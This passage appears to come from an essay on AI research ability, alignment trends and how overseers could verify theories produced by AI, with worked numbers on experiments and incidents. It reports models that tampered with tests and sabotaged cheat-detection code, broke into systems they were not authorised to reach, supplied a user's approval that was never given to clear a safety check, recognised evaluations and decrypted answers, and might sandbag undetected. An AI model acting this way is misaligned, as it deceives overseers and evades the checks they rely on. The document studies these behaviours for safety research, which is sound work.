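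This is a successful new prediction, and it could matter to patients. But the model produced no explanation of why the drug works, so the result is more like predicting Ceres from Bode's rule than predicting Neptune from Newton's law.

The physics result, from early 2026, concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had calculated by hand how up to six gluons interact in an arrangement that many had assumed was impossible. The expressions quickly grew more complicated with each added gluon. GPT-5.2 simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model independently reached the same formula and proved it.

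Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, regard this as induction, which is roughly what Kepler did. They think AI agents can combine familiar ideas and explore an existing framework, but can't transform the framework. That seems a fair description of the gluon formula. Their argument that it applies generally is weaker. They say a model of human language can't get far from what people already think, but Darwin explained natural selection in ordinary English, and a language model can produce any sequence of words. Its ability to transform a framework depends on whether its training makes a good new theory likely enough to appear and to be noticed.

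### Physics with and without an answer key

*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes how fast AI has taken over calculation. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and his colleagues collected 50 problems that had no published solutions and would each take a leading expert about a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them from a single prompt each, for less than $3 a problem. At first its score seemed to be nearly 90 per cent, but when the researchers showed it the official answers to the problems it had apparently missed, it found subtle mistakes in those answers. According to a Chinese article, Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), the one real failure was on a brain-teaser that required slightly breaking the rules, which is suggestive but weak evidence because it is a single problem.

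Andreas Karch, who wrote one of the faulty answers, now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it nearly always produces a comment. Another physicist reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had taken ten hours to reproduce the core of his doctoral thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of calculation. Raju told Kagan-Kans that AI had reached the limit of well-defined calculations that people can do, and that he wouldn't produce a second set of problems.

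Physicists don't yet credit AI with any major discovery, according to another Chinese article, Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026). It estimates that AI's progress in physics is 6 to 12 months behind its progress in mathematics. Even OpenAI's proof that the theory of the strong force is mathematically well defined mainly confirmed what physicists had assumed.

The article also reports that researchers have used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new approach to quantum gravity, the subject Altman chose for his test. Nobody can say whether it is right, because the machines needed to observe quantum effects of gravity are far beyond present technology. If an AI had found the correct theory in October, physicists might not have known by December, so the lack of a recognised discovery is weaker evidence in this field than in mathematics.

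### Running experiments and choosing questions

AI research is easier to study because many experiments take only hours. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model investigates a problem that someone else has chosen. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model interprets the result and decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill shouldn't affect the scores. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip.

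For comparison, 24 experts attempted the tasks, at least two on each, and the best attempt set the human standard. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, says the experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Microsoft Research. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same score. The model would take about 17 hours to do what took the expert 40. The margin of error is 9 to 35 hours, so the model was probably better, but it is hard to say by how much. An average expert attempt cost about 30 times as much as one by the model.

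Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has long considered creativity a key factor in how soon AI could improve itself. He now thinks it more likely that such self-improvement will become fully possible in 2027.

Sherburn's definition of research taste also includes picking interesting problems, which TasteVal doesn't measure. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* calls this strategic taste and compares it to choosing which mountain to climb, as opposed to how to climb it.

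Models look weaker on strategic taste. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Over 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 77 per cent for people. Tossing a coin would do as well in about 4 per cent of such tests. Agreement with experts is an imperfect standard, though, because, as RAND notes, what researchers find interesting is more arbitrary than they like to admit.

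Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, where designing an experiment is not separated from the rest of the job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

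In an example from the previous month, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Astra could produce an explanation, but it failed to criticise it by asking what else might have caused the failures, as a good scientist would have.

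### Why models might experiment well and theorise badly

Part of the gap comes from differences between the tests. TasteVal gives a model a problem, a score to improve and a reliable coder. In Epoch's tasks, the model has to notice for itself when its result is wrong or unimportant.

*LLM Daydreaming* (Branwen, 2025) suggests that models lack two things human researchers have. The first is continual learning, since a model loses its conclusions when a session ends. Branwen compares this to amnesia that prevents people from forming new memories, and knows of nobody with that condition who has produced a major new idea. The second is background thinking, which people do even when they aren't working on a problem, while a model thinks only in response to a prompt.

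Branwen proposes a "day-dreaming loop" as a remedy. A program picks two facts at random, one model looks for a surprising connection between them, and another judges whether the connection is worth keeping. The program stores the good ideas so that later rounds can combine them with others. A store of 10,000 facts contains nearly 50 million pairs, and almost none of them produce an idea worth keeping. But each stored idea adds another 10,000 pairs, so the number of pairs keeps growing. Branwen guesses that the loop could cost up to 20 times as much as ordinary use.

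Branwen's essay tried to explain why language models had made no breakthroughs, but they since have. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a model doesn't need Branwen's kind of continual learning for every important discovery. Continual learning may matter less in mathematics because a researcher with amnesia could still make a lot of progress with a notebook in which every line had been checked. An experimental scientist's notebook also contains false leads and misread results, and learning from those takes judgement. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) offers some support for Branwen's view, reporting that AI seemed to struggle to learn from experience in a test based on a complex board game.

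People may also be asking models for theories in the wrong way. *DN-Hypo-Pipeline* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most systems generate hypotheses by recombining published ones. Its system starts with a phenomenon, describes the process behind it in general terms, and searches for laws that connect those terms. It then constructs an explanation from which the phenomenon follows. Human and AI judges preferred its hypotheses to those from a plain prompt, and the researchers turned the two best into working algorithms.

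So far the method has been tried only on modelling in data science, and it relies on laws that somebody has already stated. It might explain the tides if it were given Newton's law of gravity, but it isn't designed to come up with that law.

Training may be the most important cause. Developers can automatically reward millions of correct proofs and calculations, but it may take a decade to find out whether a question was worth asking. The results fit this pattern fairly well, since models are strongest at calculations with definite answers, somewhat weaker at designing experiments, and weakest at choosing questions.

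### Slopes and steps

The orbit experiments, the SDPO test and the laboratory results can't show whether the ability to explain develops gradually, because they don't measure it across successive models.

Progress in designing political science studies looks most like a sudden jump. Yang (2026), in *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化*, a Chinese report on Hall and Myers's test, says that GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9 per cent of the time and that models stayed weak for nearly two years. From January 2026, new models could construct natural experiments, such as comparing districts that a party narrowly won with districts it narrowly lost. GPT-6.2 Astra now wins 93 per cent of the time, a gain of about 850 points on the chess rating scale. If the models had improved steadily on that scale, they would have passed through 24, 50 and 76 per cent at roughly equal intervals.

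But natural experiments are an established method, which the models had to learn to use well. The models have made no similar jump in choosing questions, which is closer to what Deutsch has in mind. No model passed 50 per cent before 2026, and since then only Fable 5.1 has clearly beaten Snyder. OpenAI's newest large models do worse than some cheaper ones.

Scores on Raju's physics problems rose even faster. Leading models solved about 60 per cent in September, and Astra solved 98 per cent once the full set was ready in October. If each problem took 50 steps, as in the earlier example, the error rate per step would have to fall about 25-fold, from 1 per cent to 0.04 per cent. However, the September figure was preliminary, and two measurements so close together can't distinguish fast but gradual improvement from a sudden jump.

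TasteVal found that the models' research taste, measured by how much computing they save, doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. The new rate amounts to a tenfold gain in ten months, with a margin of error from about 4-fold to 60-fold. But research taste measured by the same models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months, with no change of pace.

We can use made-up numbers to show how both could be true. Suppose an expert's score rises quickly at first and then levels off, and we rate a model by how long the expert took to reach the model's final score.

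| Model's final score | Hours the expert took to reach it | Model's rating (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 1/8 |
| 60 | 10 | 1/4 |
| 70 | 20 | 1/2 |
| 75 | 40 | 1 |

If new models gain five points on the score every four months, the rating doubles after 16 months, again after another 8, and again after another 4. The score climbs at a constant rate, but the rating grows faster and faster as the models approach the expert. TasteVal's change of pace may have another cause, but a sharp acceleration in such a rating doesn't by itself show that the models have gained a new kind of ability. Such an acceleration would still matter to overseers, because the rating reflects how much research a company can do with the computers it has.

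## Whether alignment worsens as AI gets better at research

AI models became much better at research in 2026, so there should already be some evidence of how this affects their behaviour. Misbehaviour should rise as models learn to do original research if Soares is right that such research requires dangerous goal-seeking, but not if Millidge is right that alignment generalizes further than ability. On Bengio's view, misbehaviour should depend on how much developers reward a model for results, whether or not the model creates theories.

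Soares expects even a model with the wrong goals to behave well while people can stop it, so a low rate of misbehaviour wouldn't refute him. A high rate in a model that does no original research wouldn't support his view much either, since something other than original research must have caused it.

### What would change Soares's or Karnofsky's mind

In *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Karnofsky tried to name observations that would settle the argument. He proposed that Soares should change his mind if AI does really useful alignment research while everyone is still alive, provided that developers trained it with roughly the methods of early 2023, and that some of these systems still seem silly in important ways and show little sign of reflecting on their goals. To set the bar for useful research, he listed about a dozen papers and posts, including the report on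 the guarded vault. An AI would have to be the main contributor to something as impressive as the weaker items on the list, and the work would have to show a real struggle with the problem rather than a trick.

Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI often led research as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment.

AI now leads research at that level, at least in mathematics. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model also solved two open problems about black holes before its release. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the same model shows "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in biology, such as overrating the novelty of a minor variation. The condition about training is doubtful, because developers now reward results far more than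 they did in 2023.

The agents that reduced ten alignment failures in August did useful alignment research, but they had scores to improve, whereas the vault report described a problem that few people had seen clearly. Soares could reasonably say that the agents' work falls short of Karnofsky's standard.

Soares doubted that the AI's papers would give a clear signal, because he thought much of the alignment work that gave other people hope was obviously hopeless. Karnofsky admitted that if he found the papers impressive and Soares didn't, each would think he had been proved right. They could reduce this problem by rating a mixture of human and AI papers without knowing which were which. Karnofsky had no similar test for their disagreement about avoiding obvious harm, because Soares expects trouble mainly in situations unlike any seen in training.

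### Learning to cheat

Controlled experiments can show what causes misbehaviour, even in models that aren't doing original research. Several are about reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade without doing what the grade was meant to reward. For example, a model asked to fix a program might change the tests so the broken program passes.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to deceive people and cooperate with malicious users, though nobody had rewarded it for either. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheats, it tried to weaken the code about 12 per cent of the time. Standard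 safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on tasks where it acted more independently.

Most of the wider misbehaviour didn't appear when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, even though the model cheated just as readily. So the skill of cheating wasn't enough to cause it. Without that permission, the model seems to have learned something more general from breaking what it took to be the rules.

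These were ordinary programming tasks, so the finding supports Bengio's worry about rewarding results more than Soares's worry about original research. The researchers also made cheating unusually easy to learn, so the experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

A milder case occurred in the training of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that some tasks accidentally rewarded guessing login details, and that the model began guessing them in other tasks too. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training. Overall, though, Mythos 5.1's rate of successful cheating during training was at or near the lowest of any recent Claude model.

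### Whether good behaviour spreads too

In 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the opposite effect in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model write difficult conversations about subjects such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation called for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, and came with criteria for a good answer. They then trained two models with equal computing power. One received OpenAI's usual training, and the other received these conversations in place of 5 per cent of that training.

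The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 independently designed alignment tests. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

For a stricter test, the team used only conversations about health and measured behaviour in other areas. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including these:

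| Test (a higher score is better) | Usual training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible programming tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in its written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Answers to questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. The topics of the conversations don't explain the gains, because when the team kept the full set of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, none of ten representative tests improved significantly.

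This is good evidence for Millidge's side, but people already understand health and programming well enough to write the criteria. Soares worries about a model that has developed concepts its trainers lack. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that openness to correction was still a relative weakness of recent models, and Soares expects that trait to be especially hard to preserve.

Alignment may not be a single quality that rises or falls. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only about 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, but a model's score on one test is of little use for predicting its score on another.

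### Random errors and consistent ones

Soares expects a model that does research to pursue something consistently. Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), asked whether models' mistakes look like that, or whether models go wrong differently each time. They used a standard formula:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how far its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always says 110 has a bias of 10, so its bias² is 100, and it has no variance. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias and a variance of 100. The two are equally inaccurate, but only the first model's errors could come from pursuing the wrong goal.

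As models spent longer reasoning or acting, a larger share of their error was random. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often at least as random. This counts against the idea that long, difficult work makes today's models single-minded, and suggests that their failures on such work will often be more like industrial accidents than deliberate schemes.

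But a larger random share doesn't mean that consistent errors are getting smaller. Suppose bias² (consistent error) and variance (random error) both start at 100. If bias² falls to 50 and variance falls to 75, the random share rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and both kinds of error have shrunk. If bias² instead rises to 200 and variance to 300, the random share also rises to 60 per cent, but the consistent error has doubled. Reward hacking is a consistent error, since a model that finds a reliable cheat will tend to use it again.

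### Successive models in 2026

Alignment has not steadily worsened as models have improved, by the developers' own measurements. In April Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to the earlier Opus 4.8. In September it found that Mythos 5.1 had improved on Mythos 5 but was slightly worse than Opus 5.

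Mythos 5.1 misbehaved less than the much weaker Sonnet 5, even though it was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. This suggests that misbehaviour does not simply rise with ability.

OpenAI reports a larger improvement on a test it built of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, never did. Astra also solved 49 of Raju's 50 physics problems, so its measured alignment and research ability improved together.

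Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August because of what its models had done in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

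The rate was much higher in the British test in which an agent posted malicious code on GitHub. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope, some affecting real people, in 9 of 43 runs. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses in public versions. The models in these incidents were trying to break into computers rather than explain anything.

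Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 gives some support to Soares's argument. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it checked, the model got round a restriction. In one case, a safety check required the user's approval, and the model supplied approval that the user had never given. This is a small example of a model treating an overseer's check as an obstacle. But the model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of an independent goal.

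### More chances to misbehave

Better research models also work for longer and with less supervision. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unacceptable at each step. On a task of 50 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 per cent

On a task of 5,000 steps, the chance of an incident is about 39 per cent. A company that gave the model longer tasks would see many more incidents even if the model's behaviour at each step hadn't changed. More capable models can also do more harm when they misbehave, which is how Mythos Preview could be the best-aligned model so far and still likely pose the greatest alignment-related risk.

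Developers also change the training. A new model has usually had more training that rewards results, which MacDiarmid and colleagues showed can cause misbehaviour, and more alignment training, which Jagadeesh and colleagues showed can reduce it. Comparing two released models therefore doesn't separate these effects from any effect of research ability.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. METR (2026), which tests AI models independently, considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. But *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it deliberately limited the skills most useful for speeding up AI development. In areas such as improving the design of language models, the new model is only about as good as Opus 5.5. Its alignment results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when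 a model gets better at AI research.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested will look better behaved as it gets better at recognising tests. Opus 4.6 could already recognise some tests in March. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which it worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

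Anthropic now looks for evaluation awareness by reading a model's internal activity. A judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which was 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

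These figures don't show whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, and cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates this. In an extreme case, a model might misbehave in 10 per cent of situations it believes are real and never in ones it recognises as tests. If it recognises 32 per cent of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.68 × 10, or 6.8 per cent. If it recognises 43 per cent, the measured rate falls to 5.7 per cent. The model would seem to have improved by about a sixth, though its behaviour in real use was the same.

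One outside experiment suggests that the effect can be much larger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, sometimes telling them that the task was part of a test of their behaviour. Telling them this reduced Fable 5.2's use of the shortcut from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also took the shortcut less often than Fable 5.1 when neither was told about the test, so it may have been better behaved, better at suspecting a test, or both.

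The same doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra's perfect score. OpenAI acknowledges that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show, and that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if the model secretly underperformed on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it". The fall from 48 per cent to zero could therefore overstate the improvement by an unknown amount, although none of this is evidence that Astra is faking its good behaviour.

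A model can recognise a test without being able to create theories, but better reasoning helps with both. So if research ability does make models less aligned, the tests may become less reliable just as the effect appears. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its own argument that models may recognise tests without anyone noticing, and that their inclinations may change suddenly as they grow.

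### Isolating the effect of theory-making

A fair comparison would start with four copies of the same model. Two would train on problems that need a new theory, such as reaching a discovery that has been withheld from them, using only evidence that predates it. The other two would train on equally hard problems that known methods can solve. Within each pair, the trainers would reward one copy for correct results and the other for sound reasoning, whatever the result. All four would get the same computing power, tools, task lengths and alignment training.

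If Soares is right, both copies that learned to create theories should misbehave more than their counterparts. If rewarding results causes the misbehavior, the two copies trained that way should misbehave more, whichever problems they trained on. If alignment generalizes as well as Millidge expects, the copies should differ little. The researchers would need tests that the copies couldn't distinguish from real work, including some research that goes beyond anything in their training.

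None of the experiments above makes this comparison. MacDiarmid and colleagues varied whether a model learned to cheat, Jagadeesh and colleagues varied which behaviour they rewarded, and Hägele and colleagues looked at model size and task length. The OpenAI design comes closest because it changed a small part of the training and kept the amount of computing the same. Someone could adapt it by changing the kind of problem instead.

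The experiment would be expensive if misbehaviour were rare. To be 95 per cent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, researchers need about 30,000 runs with no misbehaviour. They could afford that many runs of short programming tasks, but not of research projects that each take days.

The researchers would also have to show that the training had worked, which would be hard, since neither model in Epoch AI's test came close to matching the hidden discovery. If the copies trained to create theories were no better at it than the others, equal rates of misbehaviour would not be evidence for or against Soares's argument.

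## How people can check theories they could not have produced

Whether or not inventing theories makes an AI less trustworthy, people have to decide which of its theories to act on. This is harder than checking its proofs. If every step of a proof is right, no later discovery can undo it, but a theory can pass every test people are able to run and still be wrong. A theory can also fail those tests and be right, which is more awkward for overseers.

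### Copernicus and Galois

When Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the planets orbit the Sun, his system predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. Tao told Patel that astronomers had spent a thousand years adding corrections to Ptolemy's system. Copernicus's was much simpler, but it still used perfect circles, and it became the more accurate of the two only after Kepler replaced them with ellipses. A reviewer in 1550 who judged the two systems by their predictions would have wrongly chosen Ptolemy's.

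Aristarchus had already proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, and his critics had a good objection. If the Earth moves, the nearer stars should seem to shift against the farther ones during the year. Nobody could see a shift, so either the Earth stood still or the stars were almost unbelievably far away. They are that far away, and even the nearest star shifts by less than one arcsecond to each side, while the best naked-eye astronomers could measure only to within about 60. The prediction was correct, but it seemed to fail until telescopes were good enough to detect the shift. Friedrich Bessel published the first reliable measurement in 1838, nearly 300 years after Copernicus's book.

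Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, was slow to win acceptance for a different reason. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and wanted one for the fifth. In the 18th century Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the answer had something to do with swapping letters. However one rearranges a, b, c and d, the expression ab + cd takes only three different values, which lets one reduce a fourth-degree equation to a third-degree one. He found nothing in five letters that worked as well. Niels Abel then proved that no general formula for the fifth degree exists. A few years later Évariste Galois found a deeper reason by studying the symmetries themselves.

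The academy in Paris rejected Galois's papers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sanderson says they were not very coherent and didn't contain a complete proof, so the referees had some grounds for rejecting them. Abel had also settled the original question. Galois's work was valuable for what other people would do with it, including in physics and cryptography, and mathematicians took about a century to agree on that.

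Patel uses the term "verification loop" for how people find out whether an idea is right or useful. The loop takes seconds for a move in a computer's practice game of chess. For general relativity, it took four years, until astronomers measured starlight bending around the Sun in 1919.

AI makes long loops a bigger problem because it makes ideas easy to produce. Tao says that scientists can debate one paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they can't do this for a thousand papers a day, and AI-generated submissions are already overwhelming reviewers. Patel gives the example of Bell Labs in the 1940s, where one of many papers on signal engineering introduced the bit, and somebody had to notice that it mattered far outside telephone networks. Tao doubts that anyone can grade such an idea in isolation, since its worth depends partly on what people later build on it. If he is right,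 developers can't simply train a model to have such ideas by rewarding it for good ones, and overseers can't wait for a reliable score.

### Sorting research by how people judge it

In a 2025 essay on having AI do alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. The easiest kind to judge is what he calls "number go up" work, such as making a model better at predicting the next word. The evaluator checks the number, and the main worry is that the AI improved it by cheating.

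Carlsmith's category of normal science covers biology, physics and much of alignment research. An evaluator asks whether the experiment was well designed, what else could explain the result, and what the proposed explanation predicts next. Answering these questions takes judgement, but new experiments keep correcting that judgement, and experts in such fields usually end up agreeing. Carlsmith thinks this record is a reason for optimism about checking an AI's experimental work.

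In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, along with some alignment research, such as deciding what could go wrong with systems that nobody has built. Experts in these areas disagree for generations, and Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of telling good work from bad.

The categories depend on the tests available, not on how deep the ideas are. General relativity was normal science by this definition because astronomers could test it. Heliocentrism became easier to judge as instruments improved. Similarly, in alignment, questions about AI deception were almost purely conceptual until models became capable enough to experiment on.

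Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental part of alignment research first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual part. He admits that arguing for the safety of these automated researchers would take some conceptual work, because someone has to combine many different experiments into one judgement of risk. He hopes people could do this without extensive help from AI. The plan therefore relies on conceptual judgement where a mistake would do the most harm, though it needs much less of it than solving the whole problem would.

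People also judge work by where it came from. Someone who can't check every page of a string theory textbook may trust it because they know the working methods of the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith points out that we often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to get things right, and that this evidence is harder to get for an AI. An AI's record on problems with known answers is some evidence, but the AI may behave differently on problems where nobody can check its work.

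### A theory of why a training method is safe

Suppose a company has its models do honest work for a long time before giving them any task where cheating would increase their reward. Models trained in this order cheat less, and the company's best AI system proposes that this is because training strengthens whichever motive leads a model to earn reward. If wanting to do the job properly already earns a model nearly all the available reward, a later opportunity to cheat adds too little reward to develop a competing motive. If this theory is right, the method should also work on far more capable models, and the company would like to use it on its next one.

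| Part of the theory | What overseers can test | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The order of training matters | Whether cheating returns when they swap the two stages in small models | That large models learn in the same way |
| The first motive to form wins | Whether honest work fails to remove a bad motive that they planted first | That a planted motive acts like one that arises by accident |
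| The model wants to do the job properly | Whether it cheats when a chance to cheat looks real | That it hasn't recognised the test |
| The method will work in the next model | Very little until they have trained it | Nearly everything |

The test in the second row is a good one because the theory makes the surprising prediction that honest work won't remove the planted motive. Someone who merely thought that honest work was good for models might expect the motive to disappear. If it remains, the theory has passed a test it could easily have failed.

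The last row is harder. Suppose the company has measured cheating in models of three sizes, each trained with ten times as much computing as the one before, and found rates of 4, 2 and 1 per cent. If n is the number of tenfold increases, this formula fits:

rate = 4 × (½)ⁿ

It predicts 0.5 per cent for the next model, where n = 3. But so far this formula fits equally well:

rate = 4 × (½)ⁿ + n(n − 1)(n − 2)

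The extra term is zero for all three models the company has tested, and 6 for the next one, so the predicted rate is 6.5 per cent. The second formula looks contrived, but something like it could be true if the next model were the first to recognise the tests or to find a new way of cheating. The measurements can't rule this out. The company prefers the first formula because of the theory, so it is relying on the theory for the part it can't yet test.

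The overseers could ask another AI to look for flaws and omissions in the theory. If the AI names one, people can usually check whether it is real. If it finds none, they learn much less, because an AI that had missed a flaw would give the same answer. They also have to assume that "doing the job properly" means the same to the AI as to them, although its concepts may differ from theirs.

Anthropic made a real argument of this sort in its August 2026 risk report. It concluded that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gave four supporting arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training these models received, and tests of their behaviour. Based on any one argument alone, it rated such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

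The combined strength of four moderate arguments depends on how independent they are. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, and that each argument is three times as likely to come out well for an aligned model as for a misaligned one. If the arguments are independent and all four come out well, the odds fall to 1 to 324, or about 0.3 per cent. If all four came out well for one shared reason, such as the model's skill at hiding misalignment, they count as one argument, and the risk is still nearly 8 per cent. Deciding how much the arguments overlap is conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense.

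Outsiders have started to examine such arguments, with limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's own document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing. The risk report also includes a review by Claude, which could find real mistakes but probably won't catch an error in the argument that Claude would also make.

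### Debates and weaker supervisors

The proof checker Lean can check any mathematics in the company's theory, but not whether the theory's assumptions describe real networks. Lean could confirm the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had read it, because experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Nobody has written a formal statement of "this model is safe" that captures what people mean by it, so Lean could verify a proof of a statement that doesn't mean the model is safe.

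Debate can cover more subjects. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge chooses between them. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than to expose. In a 2024 experiment, Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read, while the AI debaters could quote from them. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help.

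But the debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story. Two AIs arguing about whether the training method will work in the next model have no such text. They can point to experiments, which helps with the first rows of the table, but for the last row they can only offer more arguments. Carlsmith thinks a large team of non-experts would struggle to judge new work in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AIs debate it. He thinks experts may be in the same position once AI is far enough ahead of them.

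A weaker model can also supervise a stronger one. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included, and found that GPT-4 did much better than its teacher. They measured how much of the gap it had closed. If the weak model scores 60, the strong one would score 90 after training on correct answers, and it scores 84 after training on the weak model's answers, then it has recovered

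(84 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 80 per cent

of the difference. Their best method came close to this on a set of language tasks, but did much worse at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. The researchers could calculate the percentage because they had the correct answers. For a new theory nobody has the 90, so overseers would know that the strong model had improved on its teacher's opinion in other subjects and would have to hope that it had done so again.

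Results from contests between models are less encouraging. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues studied a chain in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one, using games in which skill is rated on a scale like the one used in chess. For a total gap of 400 points across the chain, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debating game, but only 10 per cent of the time in a game about finding a back door hidden in code. In these games the stronger model tries to beat its overseer. An honest AI with a difficult theory would be easier to oversee, but its overseers would need a way to know it was honest.

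### Reading internal activity

One way to find out is to look inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses two copies of a model. The first receives a snapshot of the original's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. The second sees only the words and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt numbers closely match the original ones.

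The training doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so in principle the two copies could develop a code that people can't read. But the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sensibly confirmed their findings with other methods, because a fluent description of a model's thoughts is easy to believe even if it is wrong.
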